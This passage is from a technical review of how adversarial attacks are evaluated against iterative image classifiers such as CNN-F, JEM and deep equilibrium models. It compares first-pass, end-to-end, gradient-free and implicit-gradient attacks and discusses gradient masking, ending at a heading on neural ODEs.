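In the first pass, the layers after the encoder process the features $h_0$ with convolutions, ReLU and max-pooling. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and max-pooling keeps the largest value in each small patch. CNN-F also records binary switches $z$, which mark the active units and the position of the largest value in each pooling patch.

The feedback pathway runs the same weights in reverse and generates the features of each layer from those of the layer above:

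$$g(\ell-1) = W(\ell)^{\top}\big(z(\ell)\odot g(\ell)\big).$$

Here $\ell$ indexes the layers, $W(\ell)^{\top}$ is the transposed convolution, and $\odot$ is entrywise multiplication. The switches are necessary because a few class scores contain too little information to rebuild a large feature map.

The network then moves $h_n$ a fraction $\eta$ of the way toward the generated features, and blends the features of each later layer in the same way during the next pass. From the second pass onward, the activations depend on the feedback:

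$$\text{AdaReLU}(f) = \begin{cases}\text{ReLU}(f) & \text{if } g \ge 0,\\ \text{ReLU}(-f) & \text{if } g < 0.\end{cases}$$

Pooling also changes, taking the smallest value in a patch where $g$ is negative. The new scores and switches feed the next round. Huang and colleagues want the features, switches and scores to become mutually consistent under the generative model. They expect clean images to reach that state in the first pass and perturbed images to take more rounds. The deployed prediction uses either the last scores or their average over the iterations.

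Their CIFAR-10 networks use $\eta = 0.1$ and two iterations. Substituting the update into itself gives

$$h_2 = 0.81\,h_0 + 0.09\,g_1 + 0.10\,g_2 .$$

The encoder's original output, including any changes an attacker has made to it, still makes up about four-fifths of the weight in the final features. At this step size, that share takes seven iterations to fall below half. An image that fools the first pass therefore has a good chance of fooling the last one, although the switching activations can make the passes differ by more than these weights suggest.

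### The "first" and "e2e" attacks

The first pass contains no feedback, so every operation that the "first" attack differentiates is standard and backpropagation gives the correct gradient.

Huang and colleagues' "e2e" (end-to-end) attack is a full-loop attack with a partly approximate gradient. An ordinary ReLU switches branches at $f = 0$, where both branches give zero, so its output has a kink but no jump. AdaReLU switches when $g$ crosses zero, whatever the value of $f$. If $f$ is 2, the output drops from 2 to 0. The derivative with respect to $g$ is zero on either side of the jump, so the gradient computed by backpropagation does not reflect that a slightly different image would flip the activation. Pooling and the binary switches cause the same problem.

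The main robustness plots for Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small grayscale pictures of clothing, use the first-pass attack because the end-to-end attack was weaker on networks with standard training. Under the first-pass attack, networks trained with more feedback iterations were more accurate, and a network trained with five iterations corrected more of its predictions as it ran longer. But each extra iteration also takes the deployed output further from the output that the attacker targeted, so the higher accuracy could come from greater robustness or simply from poorer transfer of the attack. The experiment does show that feedback can repair many first-pass adversarial images, especially at larger perturbations. The only evidence on whether an attacker could find other images that still fool the network after five iterations comes from the weaker end-to-end attack, under which the five-iteration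 network also did better than the plain one.

### Results on CIFAR-10

Huang and colleagues trained the CIFAR-10 networks adversarially, with a training set that included adversarial images regenerated as the networks learned. They made these images with seven PGD steps against the first pass. The training loss penalized misclassifying them, and also penalized any difference between the features that the feedback generated from an adversarial image and the features of the clean original. The networks were therefore trained to undo first-pass attacks but not to resist end-to-end ones, which should have favored the end-to-end attack at test time.

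The table gives robust accuracy in percent at a budget of 8/255, averaged over three training runs. The two SPSA columns come from an attack that uses no derivatives. "Block" is where the encoder ends and the loop begins, so a lower number puts more layers inside the loop. It is 5 in the last two rows. "Clean weight" is the weight of clean images in the training loss, and it is 0.05 in the first six rows.

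| Network | Readout | PGD first | PGD e2e | SPSA first | SPSA e2e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block 5 (main result) | Last | 48.90 | 49.35 | 68.75 | 51.46 |
| Block 5 (main result) | Average | 48.72 | 55.02 | 71.56 | 58.83 |
| Block 4 | Last | 47.97 | 56.40 | 69.90 | 58.75 |
| Block 4 | Average | 47.03 | 63.59 | 70.42 | 65.63 |
| Block 3 | Last | 46.03 | 60.48 | 68.43 | 64.14 |
| Block 3 | Average | 45.61 | 67.44 | 68.75 | 70.15 |
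| Clean weight 0.1 | Last | 47.65 | 56.93 | 66.51 | 61.25 |
| Clean weight 0.5 | Last | 45.98 | 59.16 | 72.13 | 59.53 |

For the main network with the last-iteration readout, the two PGD attacks give 48.90% and 49.35%, a difference smaller than their run-to-run variation of 1.3 and 2.6 points. The first-pass attack is stronger by 6.3 points with the average readout, and by 14.5 points with the last-iteration readout when the loop starts at block 3.

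In the block-3 result, first-pass images reduced the deployed network's accuracy to 46.03%, while PGD on the deployed loss reduced it only to 60.48%. So for at least 14% of the test images, the end-to-end attack missed an adversarial image that existed within the budget, even though its loss was on the right output. Reporting only the end-to-end result would have overstated this network's robustness by at least that much.

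Attacking the first pass also worked far better than attacking a separate network. Adversarial images made against a plain CNN left the main CNN-F with 66.19% accuracy, about 17 points higher than images made against its own first pass did. Unlike the plain CNN, the first pass shares its weights with the deployed loop.

### What the gradient-free attack adds

SPSA, short for simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation, estimates a gradient from loss values alone. In the version that Zoran, Chrzanowski and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Robust Image Classification Using Sequential Attention Models*, describe, the attacker draws a vector $v$ whose entries are randomly $+1$ or $-1$ and evaluates the loss a small distance $\delta$ away from the image in both directions. The estimate for pixel $i$ is

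$$\frac{L(x+\delta v) - L(x-\delta v)}{2\delta v_i} \;\approx\; \nabla_i L + \sum_{j\ne i} v_i v_j \nabla_j L .$$

The sum is noise from all the other pixels, and it averages to zero over many draws of $v$. The attacker uses the averaged estimate for an ordinary projected gradient step. This method doesn't backpropagate through the network, so missing derivatives or a deep unroll can't directly corrupt the estimate.

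The noise seriously weakens the attack on large images. If the gradient is spread evenly over $D$ color values and the attacker averages $n$ draws, the signal-to-noise ratio of each estimated derivative is about $\sqrt{n/D}$. Zoran and colleagues used 4,096 draws on images with 150,528 values, so the ratio is about 0.17. At that ratio, the estimated sign would be correct only about 57% of the time. Even on the smaller CIFAR-10 images, SPSA reduced the accuracy of Huang and colleagues' plain CNN only to 66.61%, while PGD reduced it to 42.31%. An SPSA figure alone is therefore a poor estimate of robustness. Comparing two SPSA figures is more useful, because the optimizer is the same and only the objective differs.

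On the main network with the last-iteration readout, SPSA left 68.75% accuracy when it attacked the first pass and 51.46% when it attacked the deployed output. The full-loop objective was thus 17 points better with SPSA, whereas the two objectives were equally good with PGD. PGD's approximate gradient probably prevented it from exploiting the better objective.

Comparing PGD with SPSA on the same objective strengthens the suspicion. Backpropagated gradients made the attack about 20 points stronger than SPSA on the first pass, but only 2 points stronger on the full loop. If they had helped as much on the full loop, accuracy would have been near 32% rather than the reported 49%. This is only an extrapolation, but it gives a rough idea of how much further a good full-loop attack could lower accuracy.

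### The ablations complicate the explanation

The other rows of the table confirm one part of this reading, that the backpropagated gradient of the full loop was consistently of little use. PGD beats SPSA by 19 to 26 points in every row on the first pass, but never by more than 4.3 points on the full loop.

The advantage of the full-loop objective under SPSA is less consistent. It appears in all five rows with the last-iteration readout, but ranges from 17 points at block 5 to 4 at block 3. With the average readout, it falls from 13 points to 5 and then reverses, leaving the first-pass objective 1.4 points ahead at block 3. That reversal is smaller than the variation between training runs, but it still shows that the full-loop objective isn't reliably better for a gradient-free attacker.

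The trend from block 5 to block 3 is a bigger problem for the simple explanation. As the loop includes more layers, accuracy under end-to-end PGD rises by 11 points with the last-iteration readout, and accuracy under end-to-end SPSA rises by 13. SPSA doesn't use derivatives, so poorly approximated derivatives can't have weakened it. Greater robustness can't explain the rise either, because first-pass images became slightly more effective across the same three networks.

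The deployed loss probably became harder to search. More layers in the loop mean more activations that can flip, and each flip may add a small jump to the loss. SPSA's estimate includes jumps within the distance $\delta$, but these needn't reflect how the loss changes over the whole budget of 8/255. The first-pass loss has no such jumps, so its slope may predict the deployed loss across the budget better than the deployed loss's own local slope does. Huang and colleagues didn't measure the shape of either loss, so this is a conjecture. If it is right, a better approximation to the derivatives would fix only part of the problem, and the attacker would also need to smooth the loss or start the end-to-end search from an image already optimized against the first pass.

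The results for their adversarially trained Fashion-MNIST network, which ran a single feedback iteration, fit either explanation. At a budget of 0.1 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, with the last-iteration readout, accuracy was 79.19% under the first-pass attack and 78.34% under the end-to-end attack. PGD lowered accuracy by 8 points more than SPSA on the first pass and by 9 points more on the full loop. In this short loop, the approximate gradient was about as useful as the exact one.

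Averaging the scores makes little difference to the first-pass attack but weakens end-to-end PGD in every configuration. At least some of this effect must come from the averaged loss itself, rather than from conflicts between gradients backpropagated from different iterations, because averaging also weakens end-to-end SPSA, which does not use backpropagation, by 7 points on the main network.

In the clean-weight experiments, increasing the weight from 0.05 to 0.5 raised accuracy under end-to-end PGD from 49.35% to 59.16% but lowered accuracy under the first-pass attack from 48.90% to 45.98%. A designer who relied on end-to-end PGD alone could therefore choose the network that is more vulnerable to the first-pass attack. Huang and colleagues suggest that the higher weight may be preferable when attackers can't see the intermediate outputs. But end-to-end PGD requires access to the network's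 weights, and anyone with that access can compute the first pass. The number of iterations in this comparison is uncertain, because the text gives one training iteration but the row for a weight of 0.05 exactly repeats the results of the two-iteration network.

### Why the lowest score doesn't settle the matter

Huang and colleagues add a "Min" column, which gives the lowest mean accuracy in each row and is meant to show each model's weak spot. For the main CNN-F network, the minimum is 48.90% with the last-iteration readout and 48.72% with the average, both under the first-pass attack. The plain CNN's minimum is 42.31%.

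Taking the lowest figure is better than relying on the end-to-end result, because it keeps readers from being misled by figures such as the 60.48% at block 3. But the lowest figure is still only an upper bound on robustness. The comparison with the plain CNN is also uneven, because the attacker had the correct gradient of the deployed loss for the CNN, but for CNN-F had either the correct gradient of a different loss or an approximate gradient of the deployed one. CNN-F's 6.6-point advantage may be real, but an attack using the correct gradient of its deployed loss might reduce or remove it.

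The column also averages over training runs before taking the minimum, so it can hide that different attacks are strongest on different runs. Combining the attacks image by image would give the same or lower accuracy. With a clean weight of 0.1, end-to-end PGD left an average accuracy of 56.93%, with a variation of 9.2 points over three runs. In one of those runs, it may have been at least as strong as the first-pass attack, which left 47.65% on average.

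### Other recurrent classifiers

CNN-F's first pass was a good substitute for its full loop, but that doesn't hold for every iterative classifier. *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (2019) describes JEM, a joint energy-based model, in which the class scores $f_y$ also define how probable an image is. Before classifying an image, JEM can refine it with a few noisy steps toward higher probability:

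$$x_{n+1} = x_n + \alpha\,\nabla_x \log\sum_y e^{f_y(x_n)} + \sigma\xi_n ,$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\sigma\xi_n$ is random noise. The update and the readout are the same at every step, so attacking JEM without refinement is exactly a forward truncation to zero iterations. The researchers made adversarial images this way and tested them on JEM with one and ten refinement steps. The images transferred poorly to both.

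The search for these adversarial images probably contributed to their poor transfer. For each image, a binary search found the smallest perturbation with which PGD could cause a misclassification. The resulting image lies just beyond the decision boundary, so a slight correction may bring it back. In the CIFAR-10 experiments on CNN-F, by contrast, PGD could use the whole budget of 8/255 to push the loss as high as possible, so a fixed-budget attack on unrefined JEM might transfer better.

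The transfer test checked whether refinement repairs images. For its main robustness results, *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* used a full-loop attack, with gradients through the refinement steps and predictions averaged over five random runs. On a sample of 300 images, robustness still increased as the number of refinement steps rose from zero to one to ten. Du and Mordatch had tested an earlier energy-based classifier against attacks that did not use gradients through its refinement, so the JEM paper repeated that evaluation with the gradients included and found the model still quite robust to large perturbations.

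They also ran two gradient-free attacks on JEM. These were weaker than PGD, which they took as proof that the gradients through the refinement weren't vanishing. But the CNN-F results show that PGD can beat a gradient-free attack even when its gradients are poor. End-to-end PGD beat end-to-end SPSA in every row of the table, yet it missed many adversarial images that the first-pass attack found.

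An attack can also fail when its iteration count matches the defense. Yuan and He (2020), in *Ensemble Generative Cleaning with Feedback Loops for Defending Adversarial Attacks*, built a purifier that repeatedly feeds its cleaned image back into itself. They unrolled the loop for the attacker and disclosed the number of iterations. On CIFAR-10, ten PGD steps at 8/255 left 88.61% accuracy, compared with 91.65% on clean images. Attackers with no access to the network did better, leaving 82.78% with PGD and 79.09% with a single gradient step. A white-box attacker could always run the same black-box attacks, so the white-box attack's weaker result is a strong sign of gradient masking. A likely cause is a layer in front of the loop that converts the image into frequency components and sets the small ones to zero, which also sets their derivatives to zero. BPDA left 85.77% accuracy on a version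 with additional adversarial training, so it didn't resolve the discrepancy.

Zoran and colleagues also attacked each network with the same number of loop steps it used when deployed, and their results are more plausible. Their model, S3TA, encodes an image once with a large convolutional network. A recurrent controller then reads from the encoded image 2, 4, 8 or 16 times before the model gives its scores. They trained a separate network for each number of reads on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The attacker tried to make the network predict a randomly chosen class, within a budget of 16/255. After 1,000 PGD steps, accuracy was 34.0% with 2 reads, 38.0% with 4 and 38.7% with 16, compared with 29.5% for the same convolutional network without the controller. Zoran and colleagues describe a "computational race" between attacker and defender, but almost all of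 the defender's gain came within the first four reads.

Attacks on S3TA were stronger when the Adam optimizer replaced PGD's sign steps. On the most robust 16-step version, the change reduced accuracy from 46.7% to 36.8%, with 250 steps in both attacks. Two networks without the recurrent controller lost about 11 points from the same change, so PGD's weakness here wasn't specific to the loop. S3TA can produce class scores after every consultation, so it would be easy to attack the 16-step version at step 4 and test the images at step 16, but Zoran and colleagues report no such experiment.

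*Predify* (Choksi, Mozafari and colleagues, 2021) adds feedback to existing ImageNet classifiers. The model receives the image at every timestep, and at timestep 0 it is identical to the original classifier. Choksi and colleagues attacked 1,000 images that the network classified correctly at every timestep, and kept each image's target class the same throughout. Attack success generally fell over the timesteps, with some reversals, though the perturbation needed to fool the network grew only slightly. The setup implies a separate attack at each timestep, but they don't specify whether the gradient passed through earlier timesteps.

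In these attack experiments, each update gave a weight of 0.8 to feedforward input and 0.1 each to feedback and the previous state. This corrects the original network only slightly, much as in CNN-F, so adversarial images made at timestep 0 would probably transfer well to later timesteps, but Choksi and colleagues didn't test this. These models all date from 2019 to 2021, and their results don't show how first-pass attacks perform on the looped image classifiers of 2025 and 2026.

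## Attacking the intermediate states of equilibrium models

An equilibrium model defines its output by an equation rather than a number of iterations. If the solver reaches the solution, an attacker can differentiate the equation and ignore the solver's steps. But the solver may stop before reaching the solution, or the designer may choose to classify an earlier state. Yang et al. (NeurIPS 2022) studied both cases and found that each can make a weak model look robust.

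### How implicit differentiation skips the solver's path

The solver looks for a state at which the residual $r(z) = f(z; x) - z$ is zero. Applying $f$ over and over is the simplest method. The models in these experiments use Broyden's method, which starts from $z_0 = 0$ and computes

$$z_{n+1} = z_n - \tau H_n\, r(z_n), \qquad H_0 = -I .$$

Here $\tau$ is a step size and $H_n$ is an estimate of the inverse of the residual's derivative. If $H_n$ stayed at $-I$ and $\tau$ were 1, this would be plain iteration, $z_{n+1} = f(z_n; x)$. After each step, Broyden's method corrects $H_n$ to match how the residual changed with the state, which usually gets the solver to the fixed point sooner. Each new state therefore depends on all the earlier states.

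Implicit differentiation uses none of that path. Let $A$ and $B$ be the derivatives of $f$ with respect to the state and the image, both at $z^*$. Differentiating both sides of $z^* = f(z^*; x)$ gives

$$\frac{dz^*}{dx} = A\,\frac{dz^*}{dx} + B, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{dz^*}{dx} = (I-A)^{-1}B .$$

The gradient of the loss is $v(I - A)^{-1}B$, where $v$ is the derivative of the loss at $z^*$. Inverting $I - A$ would take too long, so a backward solver finds the row vector $u$ that satisfies $u = uA + v$, and the gradient is $uB$. If the solver used plain iteration from zero, $m$ rounds would produce $v(I + A + \dots + A^{m-1})$, the same vector as backward truncation to $m$ iterations in a loop that has already converged.

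The gradient from implicit differentiation is called "exact", and it is exact if $z^*$ is a fixed point and the readout uses $z^*$. At any other state, the formula still returns a vector, but that vector needn't be the derivative of anything the classifier computes. Suppose a loop applies $f(z; x) = -1.5z + x$ directly, eight times from zero. The fixed point is $0.4x$, so implicit differentiation gives 0.4. But the loop moves away from the fixed point and returns about $-9.85x$, so its derivative is about $-9.85$. An attacker who follows the implicit derivative therefore pushes the output in the wrong direction.

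### Estimates that use other states

The phantom gradient's $k$ extra updates start from the solver's last state, $\hat z_0 = z_N$, and are damped:

$$\hat z_{t+1} = (1-\lambda)\,\hat z_t + \lambda f(\hat z_t; x) .$$

With the loss on $\hat z_k$, and with $A_t$ and $B_t$ now taken at $\hat z_t$, the gradient is

$$\lambda\sum_{t=0}^{k-1} v\,\big(\lambda A_{k-1} + (1-\lambda)I\big)\cdots\big(\lambda A_{t+1} + (1-\lambda)I\big)\,B_t .$$

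When $k = 1$ and $\lambda = 1$, this is $vB_0$. At a true fixed point, it approaches the implicit gradient as $k$ grows if the damped steps converge.

The damping factor $\lambda$ changes which parts of the gradient unrolling recovers first. For a direction of the state in which $A$ multiplies a change by $a$, $k$ steps at the fixed point recover the share $1 - (1 - \lambda + \lambda a)^k$ of that direction's contribution. Damping slows recovery in directions that converge gradually. For $a = 0.9$, five steps recover 41% without damping and 23% at $\lambda = 0.5$. Damping also reduces oscillation. For $a = -0.9$, undamped unrolling recovers 190% after one step, 19% after two and 173% after three, while with $\lambda = 0.5$ it recovers 95% after one step and almost exactly 100% from then on.

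Yang and colleagues proposed two ways to attack an earlier state. One applies the same unroll to an intermediate state $z_n$ in place of $z_N$. The deployed solver never reaches the states that these $k$ steps produce, because it continues from $z_n$ with Broyden's method. The gradient also treats $z_n$ as a constant.

Their other method, the simultaneous adjoint, runs the backward equation alongside the forward solver. It keeps a second vector $u_n$, starting at zero, and updates it with the forward solver's own matrix:

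$$u_{n+1} = u_n - \beta\,\big(u_nA_n + v_n - u_n\big)H_n .$$

Here $A_n$ and $v_n$ are the derivatives at $z_n$, and $\beta$ is a step size. The expression in parentheses measures how far $u_n$ is from solving the backward equation at the current state. The attacker uses $u_nB_n$ as the gradient, where $B_n$ is the derivative of $f$ with respect to the image at $z_n$. The vectors $u_n$ converge to the implicit solution under certain assumptions, but the attack doesn't require this. Yang and colleagues tuned $\beta$ for attack strength. Reusing $H_n$ saves computation, but a ten-step attack with this method still took 6.5 seconds per batch, compared with 5.4 for unrolling the final state.

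An attacker can also average the gradients from all the states. This suits a readout that averages the states before computing scores, but it doesn't give that readout's exact gradient, even if the gradient from each state is exact. The exact gradient combines the average of the states' derivatives with the loss derivative $v$ taken at the average state, whereas averaging the gradients uses a separate $v$ for each state.

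None of these methods differentiates through Broyden's update, which would require tracking how each $H_n$ changes with the image. This would probably be feasible for an attacker when the solver runs eight iterations.

### A model that missed its fixed point

Yang and colleagues trained their models adversarially on CIFAR-10, with ten-step PGD at a budget of 8/255. "Exact-trained" models used the implicit gradient both to make the adversarial images and to update the weights. "Unrolling-trained" models used the phantom gradient with five steps and $\lambda = 0.5$. A label such as 8/7 gives the number of forward and backward solver iterations, in that order. The main model, DEQ-Large, has about 10 million parameters, as many as the standard convolutional network ResNet-18.

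The exact-trained 8/7 model never came near a fixed point. Its relative error $\|f(z_n; x) - z_n\| / \|f(z_n; x)\|$, which is zero at a fixed point, stayed above 0.75 at every state. The unrolling-trained model's error fell to 0.04 with the same number of iterations. The table gives the exact-trained model's accuracy in percent.

| Attack on the exact-trained 8/7 model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 78.24 |
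| PGD, 10 steps, implicit gradient | 79.97 |
| PGD, 1,000 steps, implicit gradient | 80.10 |
| PGD, 10 steps, phantom gradient | 37.07 |
| PGD, 1,000 steps, phantom gradient | 36.39 |
| Square | 5.95 |

PGD with the implicit gradient made the images slightly easier to classify. A useless gradient would have had roughly no effect, so this one seems to have pointed slightly the wrong way on average, much as in the example with the factor of −1.5. A hundred times as many steps didn't help. The phantom gradient, which uses the derivative of steps that the attacker has actually run, more than halved the accuracy. But Square, an attack that searches at random using only the class scores, found adversarial images for at least another 30% of the test set.

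In CNN-F, a gradient-free attack was weaker than PGD even where PGD's gradient was poor. Here, a gradient-free attack beat PGD by more than 30 points, which is much clearer evidence of gradient masking.

The training procedure probably encouraged the failure. Training used the implicit gradient to generate adversarial images, so once that gradient stopped working, the model trained on nearly harmless ones. Yang and colleagues also kept the version of each model that scored best under PGD with the gradient used in training. This rule would favor any versions that masked that gradient.

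More solver iterations fixed the problem. With 18 forward and 20 backward iterations, the exact-trained model had 39.92% accuracy under the implicit gradient, 40.00% under the phantom gradient and 47.20% under Square. The two gradients should agree at a fixed point, so an evaluator can treat a large gap as a warning that the solver has failed. The additional iterations slowed training from 28 images per second to 22, and the 50/50 setting slowed it to 5. Penalizing the size of $A$ more heavily in the 8/7 model did not fix the problem. With penalties up to eight times the usual one, the relative errors stayed above 0.6 and Square remained stronger than PGD.

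The gap is smaller in the unrolling-trained model, where the implicit gradient left 48.03% accuracy and the phantom gradient 42.67%. The backward solver explains little of this difference. To test whether seven backward iterations were too few to solve the linear equation, Yang and colleagues took the gradient after each of the seven and then ran up to 20. Stopping earlier weakened the attack, and continuing to 20 lowered accuracy by only about one point.

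The model's output may explain this better. In their implementation, the final state of an unrolling-trained model is the state after the damped steps, so the phantom gradient is the correct derivative of the last steps of the deployed computation and omits only the earlier ones. The implicit gradient is derived for an idealized model at an exact fixed point, which the deployed model has approached but not reached. More backward iterations solve the equation for the idealized model more accurately, but they don't bring that model closer to the deployed one.

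### Matching the attacked state to the readout

Once a solver has converged, an attack on the final state works well when the model classifies that state. Yang and colleagues then tried two other readouts, neither of which needs additional memory. The "early" readout classifies one intermediate state, and the "average" readout classifies the mean of all intermediate states. The next table gives accuracy in percent under ten-step PGD for every combination of readout and attacked state.

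| Model and readout | Clean | Adjoint, final | Adjoint, intermediate | Adjoint, averaged | Unrolled, final | Unrolled, intermediate | Unrolled, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrolling-trained 8/7, final | 78.03 | 49.81 | 59.49 | 54.91 | 42.67 | 62.24 | 51.52 |
| Unrolling-trained 8/7, early | 79.57 | 54.90 | 39.19 | 42.76 | 51.90 | 29.38 | 34.20 |
| Unrolling-trained 8/7, average | 79.67 | 51.52 | 52.43 | 49.47 | 49.02 | 55.10 | 47.12 |
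| Exact-trained 50/50, final | 73.51 | 37.77 | 70.52 | 43.70 | 36.70 | 69.29 | 48.08 |
| Exact-trained 50/50, early | 86.98 | 75.25 | 12.44 | 40.12 | 73.93 | 18.24 | 26.22 |
| Exact-trained 50/50, average | 75.12 | 40.20 | 72.41 | 45.06 | 39.18 | 68.83 | 49.10 |

In the 50/50 model, the early readout is the weakest of the three readouts, but an evaluator who attacked only the final state would have ranked it the strongest. The early readout raises clean accuracy by 13 points, and its accuracy under the final-state adjoint attack is 75.25%, twice that of the final readout. When the same method targets an intermediate state, the early readout's accuracy falls to 12.44%. The adversarial images from this second attack lower the final readout's accuracy only from 73.51% to 70.52%.

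The researchers' choice of early state exaggerates the effect. They picked the state with the highest accuracy under PGD against the final state, which is the one to which the adversarial images transferred worst. Yang and colleagues call the higher accuracy of intermediate states "robustness accumulation" and attribute it to masking, because ordinary attacks never target these states directly. The same results can be described more simply as poor transfer of adversarial images from one state to another.

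Poor transfer in both directions makes sense if the solver converges. The fixed point depends on the image but not on the path the solver takes to reach it, so a perturbation that exploits an early state's errors may have no effect once the solver has corrected them. Conversely, a perturbation that moves the fixed point may need many iterations to show its effect. Transfer also seems to depend on how many iterations separate the early state from the output. In the 8/7 model, where the early state $z_3$ is only a few iterations from the end, intermediate unrolling still lowers the final readout's accuracy from 78.03% to 62.24%. In CNN-F, whose first pass comes only two iterations before the output, transfer was much better.

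Against the final readout of the 8/7 model, unrolling the final state is nearly 20 points stronger than intermediate unrolling (42.67% against 62.24%). The comparison is somewhat unfair because Yang and colleagues chose the intermediate attack's settings to do the most damage to the early readout, then used them on all three readouts. Other intermediate settings might have done better against the final state. Still, the gap shows that an attack's success on one state is a poor guide to its success on another, so the attacker has to choose the state to suit the readout.

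Averaged gradients are the strongest attack on the average readout in the 8/7 model, but the final-state attack is strongest in the 50/50 model, by about ten points. Most of the 50 states may already be close to the fixed point, in which case their mean is too. When each readout faces its strongest attack, the average is the most robust in both models, with 47.12% and 39.18%.

### Why unrolling an earlier state worked best

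In the 8/7 model, Yang and colleagues compared attacks on the early state $z_3$ from every starting point. For the simultaneous adjoint, the best vector was $u_4$, as the formula predicts, since $u_{n+1}$ uses the loss derivative at $z_n$. For the other states too, $u_{n+1}$ was always the strongest attack on $z_n$.

With unrolling, the strongest attack on $z_3$ started from $z_1$ and took a single undamped step, while attacks that started from $z_3$ were weak. The researchers point out that unrolling applies the loss to the end of the side branch, not to the state where the branch begins. An attack that starts from $z_3$ therefore targets a state beyond $z_3$, while one that starts from $z_1$ targets $f(z_1; x)$, and the effect of the perturbation then has time to spread to $z_3$.

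This explains the failure of unrolling $z_3$ better than it explains why $z_1$ beat $z_2$, since one step from $z_2$ should land nearer to $z_3$. Truncation may account for the rest. If the early solver steps are close to plain iteration, $f(z_1; x)$ depends on the image both directly and through $z_1$, and the attack's gradient includes only one of these two routes. With one step from $z_2$, it includes one of three. An attack can thus benefit from a slightly mismatched objective if the gradient is more complete. Yang and colleagues also found that taking many steps from $z_1$ or $z_2$ weakened the attack, and they suspected inaccurate gradients. Each step would also move the loss further from $z_3$.

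Unrolling was usually the stronger of their methods. On the early readout of the 8/7 model, it left 29.38% accuracy, compared with 39.19% for the simultaneous adjoint and 43.48% for a similar method that other researchers designed to speed up training. But on the 50/50 model's early readout, the simultaneous adjoint was stronger by about six points.

### Better optimizers and easier targets

AutoAttack is a standard set of four attacks, including Square and two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. It normally beats ten-step PGD, but it often did worse on the equilibrium models. With the simultaneous adjoint at an intermediate state, the early readout of the 8/7 model kept 39.19% accuracy under PGD and 55.47% under AutoAttack. With averaged unrolled gradients, the figures were 34.20% and 49.74%.

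Yang and colleagues explain that AutoAttack overfits to whichever gradient it is given, so its adversarial images are less effective against a readout that uses other states. When the gradient and readout matched closely, AutoAttack regained its usual advantage over PGD. For example, under final-state unrolling, accuracy on the final readout was 37.27% against AutoAttack and 42.67% against PGD.

Yang and colleagues conclude that equilibrium models are competitive with ordinary networks of similar size and sometimes slightly more robust. Under AutoAttack, DEQ-Large has 48.37% accuracy and ResNet-18 has 48.51%. In the larger pair, the equilibrium model has 54.09% and the ordinary network has 52.19%. But PGD was the stronger attack on both equilibrium models. Taking each model's lower accuracy under the two attacks gives 47.12% against 48.51% for the small pair and 51.70% against 52.19% for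 the large one, so the equilibrium models are slightly behind in both. The attacks also used exact gradients only on the ordinary networks.

To check their attacks, the researchers ran them on a DEQ-Large with standard training, whose clean accuracy was 92.53%. Final-state PGD reduced the accuracy of every state from $z_2$ to $z_8$ to zero. Accuracy never exceeded 11.45% for any readout under any attack, and unrolling reduced the accuracy of both the final and the average readouts to 0%.

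A likely reason is that a network without adversarial training has adversarial images in so many directions, and so close to the original, that a budget of 8/255 is far more than an attacker needs. Even a rough gradient for a neighboring state is then enough to find one. Adversarial training removes the easy directions, and the remaining ones depend more on the exact state under attack. Yang and colleagues take the result as proof that their attacks are "reliably strong". The result does rule out a coding error that would make the attacks fail everywhere, but a target that every attack defeats can't be used to tell which attacks would miss adversarial images on a harder one. Even here, the simultaneous adjoint at the final state left 8.90%, compared with 0% for unrolling.

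### Training and correcting the solver's path

A defender can try to protect every state that an attacker could target. Yang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of DEQs with Explicit Regulations Along the Neural Dynamics*, tried this in two ways with the same 8-iteration architecture. In training, they computed the loss at a randomly chosen state instead of always using the last one. At test time, they interrupted the solver after every second iteration and adjusted the input image with ten small gradient steps to lower the entropy of the current prediction. They did this because they had noticed that adversarial images usually produce higher-entropy predictions than clean ones.

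Their evaluation covered many more intermediate attacks than the first paper did. They unrolled each of the eight states for one to nine steps, with $\lambda$ at 0.5 or 1, and reported the lowest of the 144 resulting accuracies. The deployed readout was always the second-to-last state. On each of the eight models, accuracy under the best of these attacks was 0.9 to 5.7 points lower than under ordinary final-state PGD. The largest gap was between 54.91% with final-state PGD and 49.22% with the broader search.

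The details of the strongest attack on their best model mostly reconcile this with the earlier result, in which intermediate unrolling was a poor attack on the final state. The attack started from $z_3$ but took five damped steps, so its loss was on a state well beyond $z_3$ and presumably much closer to the readout. The state that carries the loss has to suit the readout, while the state where differentiation begins mainly determines how much of the gradient survives.

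Yang, Li and colleagues also found that $\lambda = 0.5$ always gave stronger attacks than $\lambda = 1$, the reverse of the earlier finding. On their best model, the strongest undamped attack left 59.14% accuracy and the strongest damped one left 55.18%. One step was best from every starting state without damping, while four to eight were best with it. They infer that damped gradients become more accurate with more steps. Oscillating directions would produce this pattern, since undamped unrolling alternately overshoots and undershoots when $a$ is close to −1. The different readouts may explain why $\lambda = 1$ worked better in the earlier paper. The target there was $z_3$, and a long damped unroll would have moved the loss past that state.

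TRADES is a form of adversarial training that penalizes differences between predictions on clean and perturbed images. With TRADES, the two changes together raised accuracy under PGD from 50.46% to 55.18%, but accuracy under AutoAttack only from 50.33% to 51.50%. AutoAttack was now usually the stronger attack, and Yang, Li and colleagues attribute this to the better gradients it got from their search over starting states and step counts.

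The test-time correction deserves more suspicion than the change in training. Their formula for the unrolled attack contains only $f$ and the damping, so its gradient doesn't include how the ten entropy-reducing steps respond to the image. They considered BPDA unnecessary because the correction takes place within the forward pass, but they didn't report an attack that differentiates through the correction either. In their transfer test, the attack gained almost nothing from targeting the corrected model. That model's accuracy was 55.19% on images made against the model without the correction and 55.18% on images made against the corrected model itself.

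The gain might survive an attack on the full corrected loop, or it might disappear. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* is a reason to expect some loss, because the reported robustness of all nine test-time defenses it examined was too high.

Later papers on equilibrium models refer to the 2022 attacks. *How Robust Are Energy-Based Models Trained With Equilibrium Propagation?* (2024) notes that evaluations with inexact gradients have raised concerns about masking, and that equilibrium models aren't robust without adversarial training or some other addition. *Lipschitz Multiscale Deep Equilibrium Models* (2026) cites Yang, Pang and Liu as a study of how to attack these models without misjudging them.

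### Neural ODEs and the choice of solver

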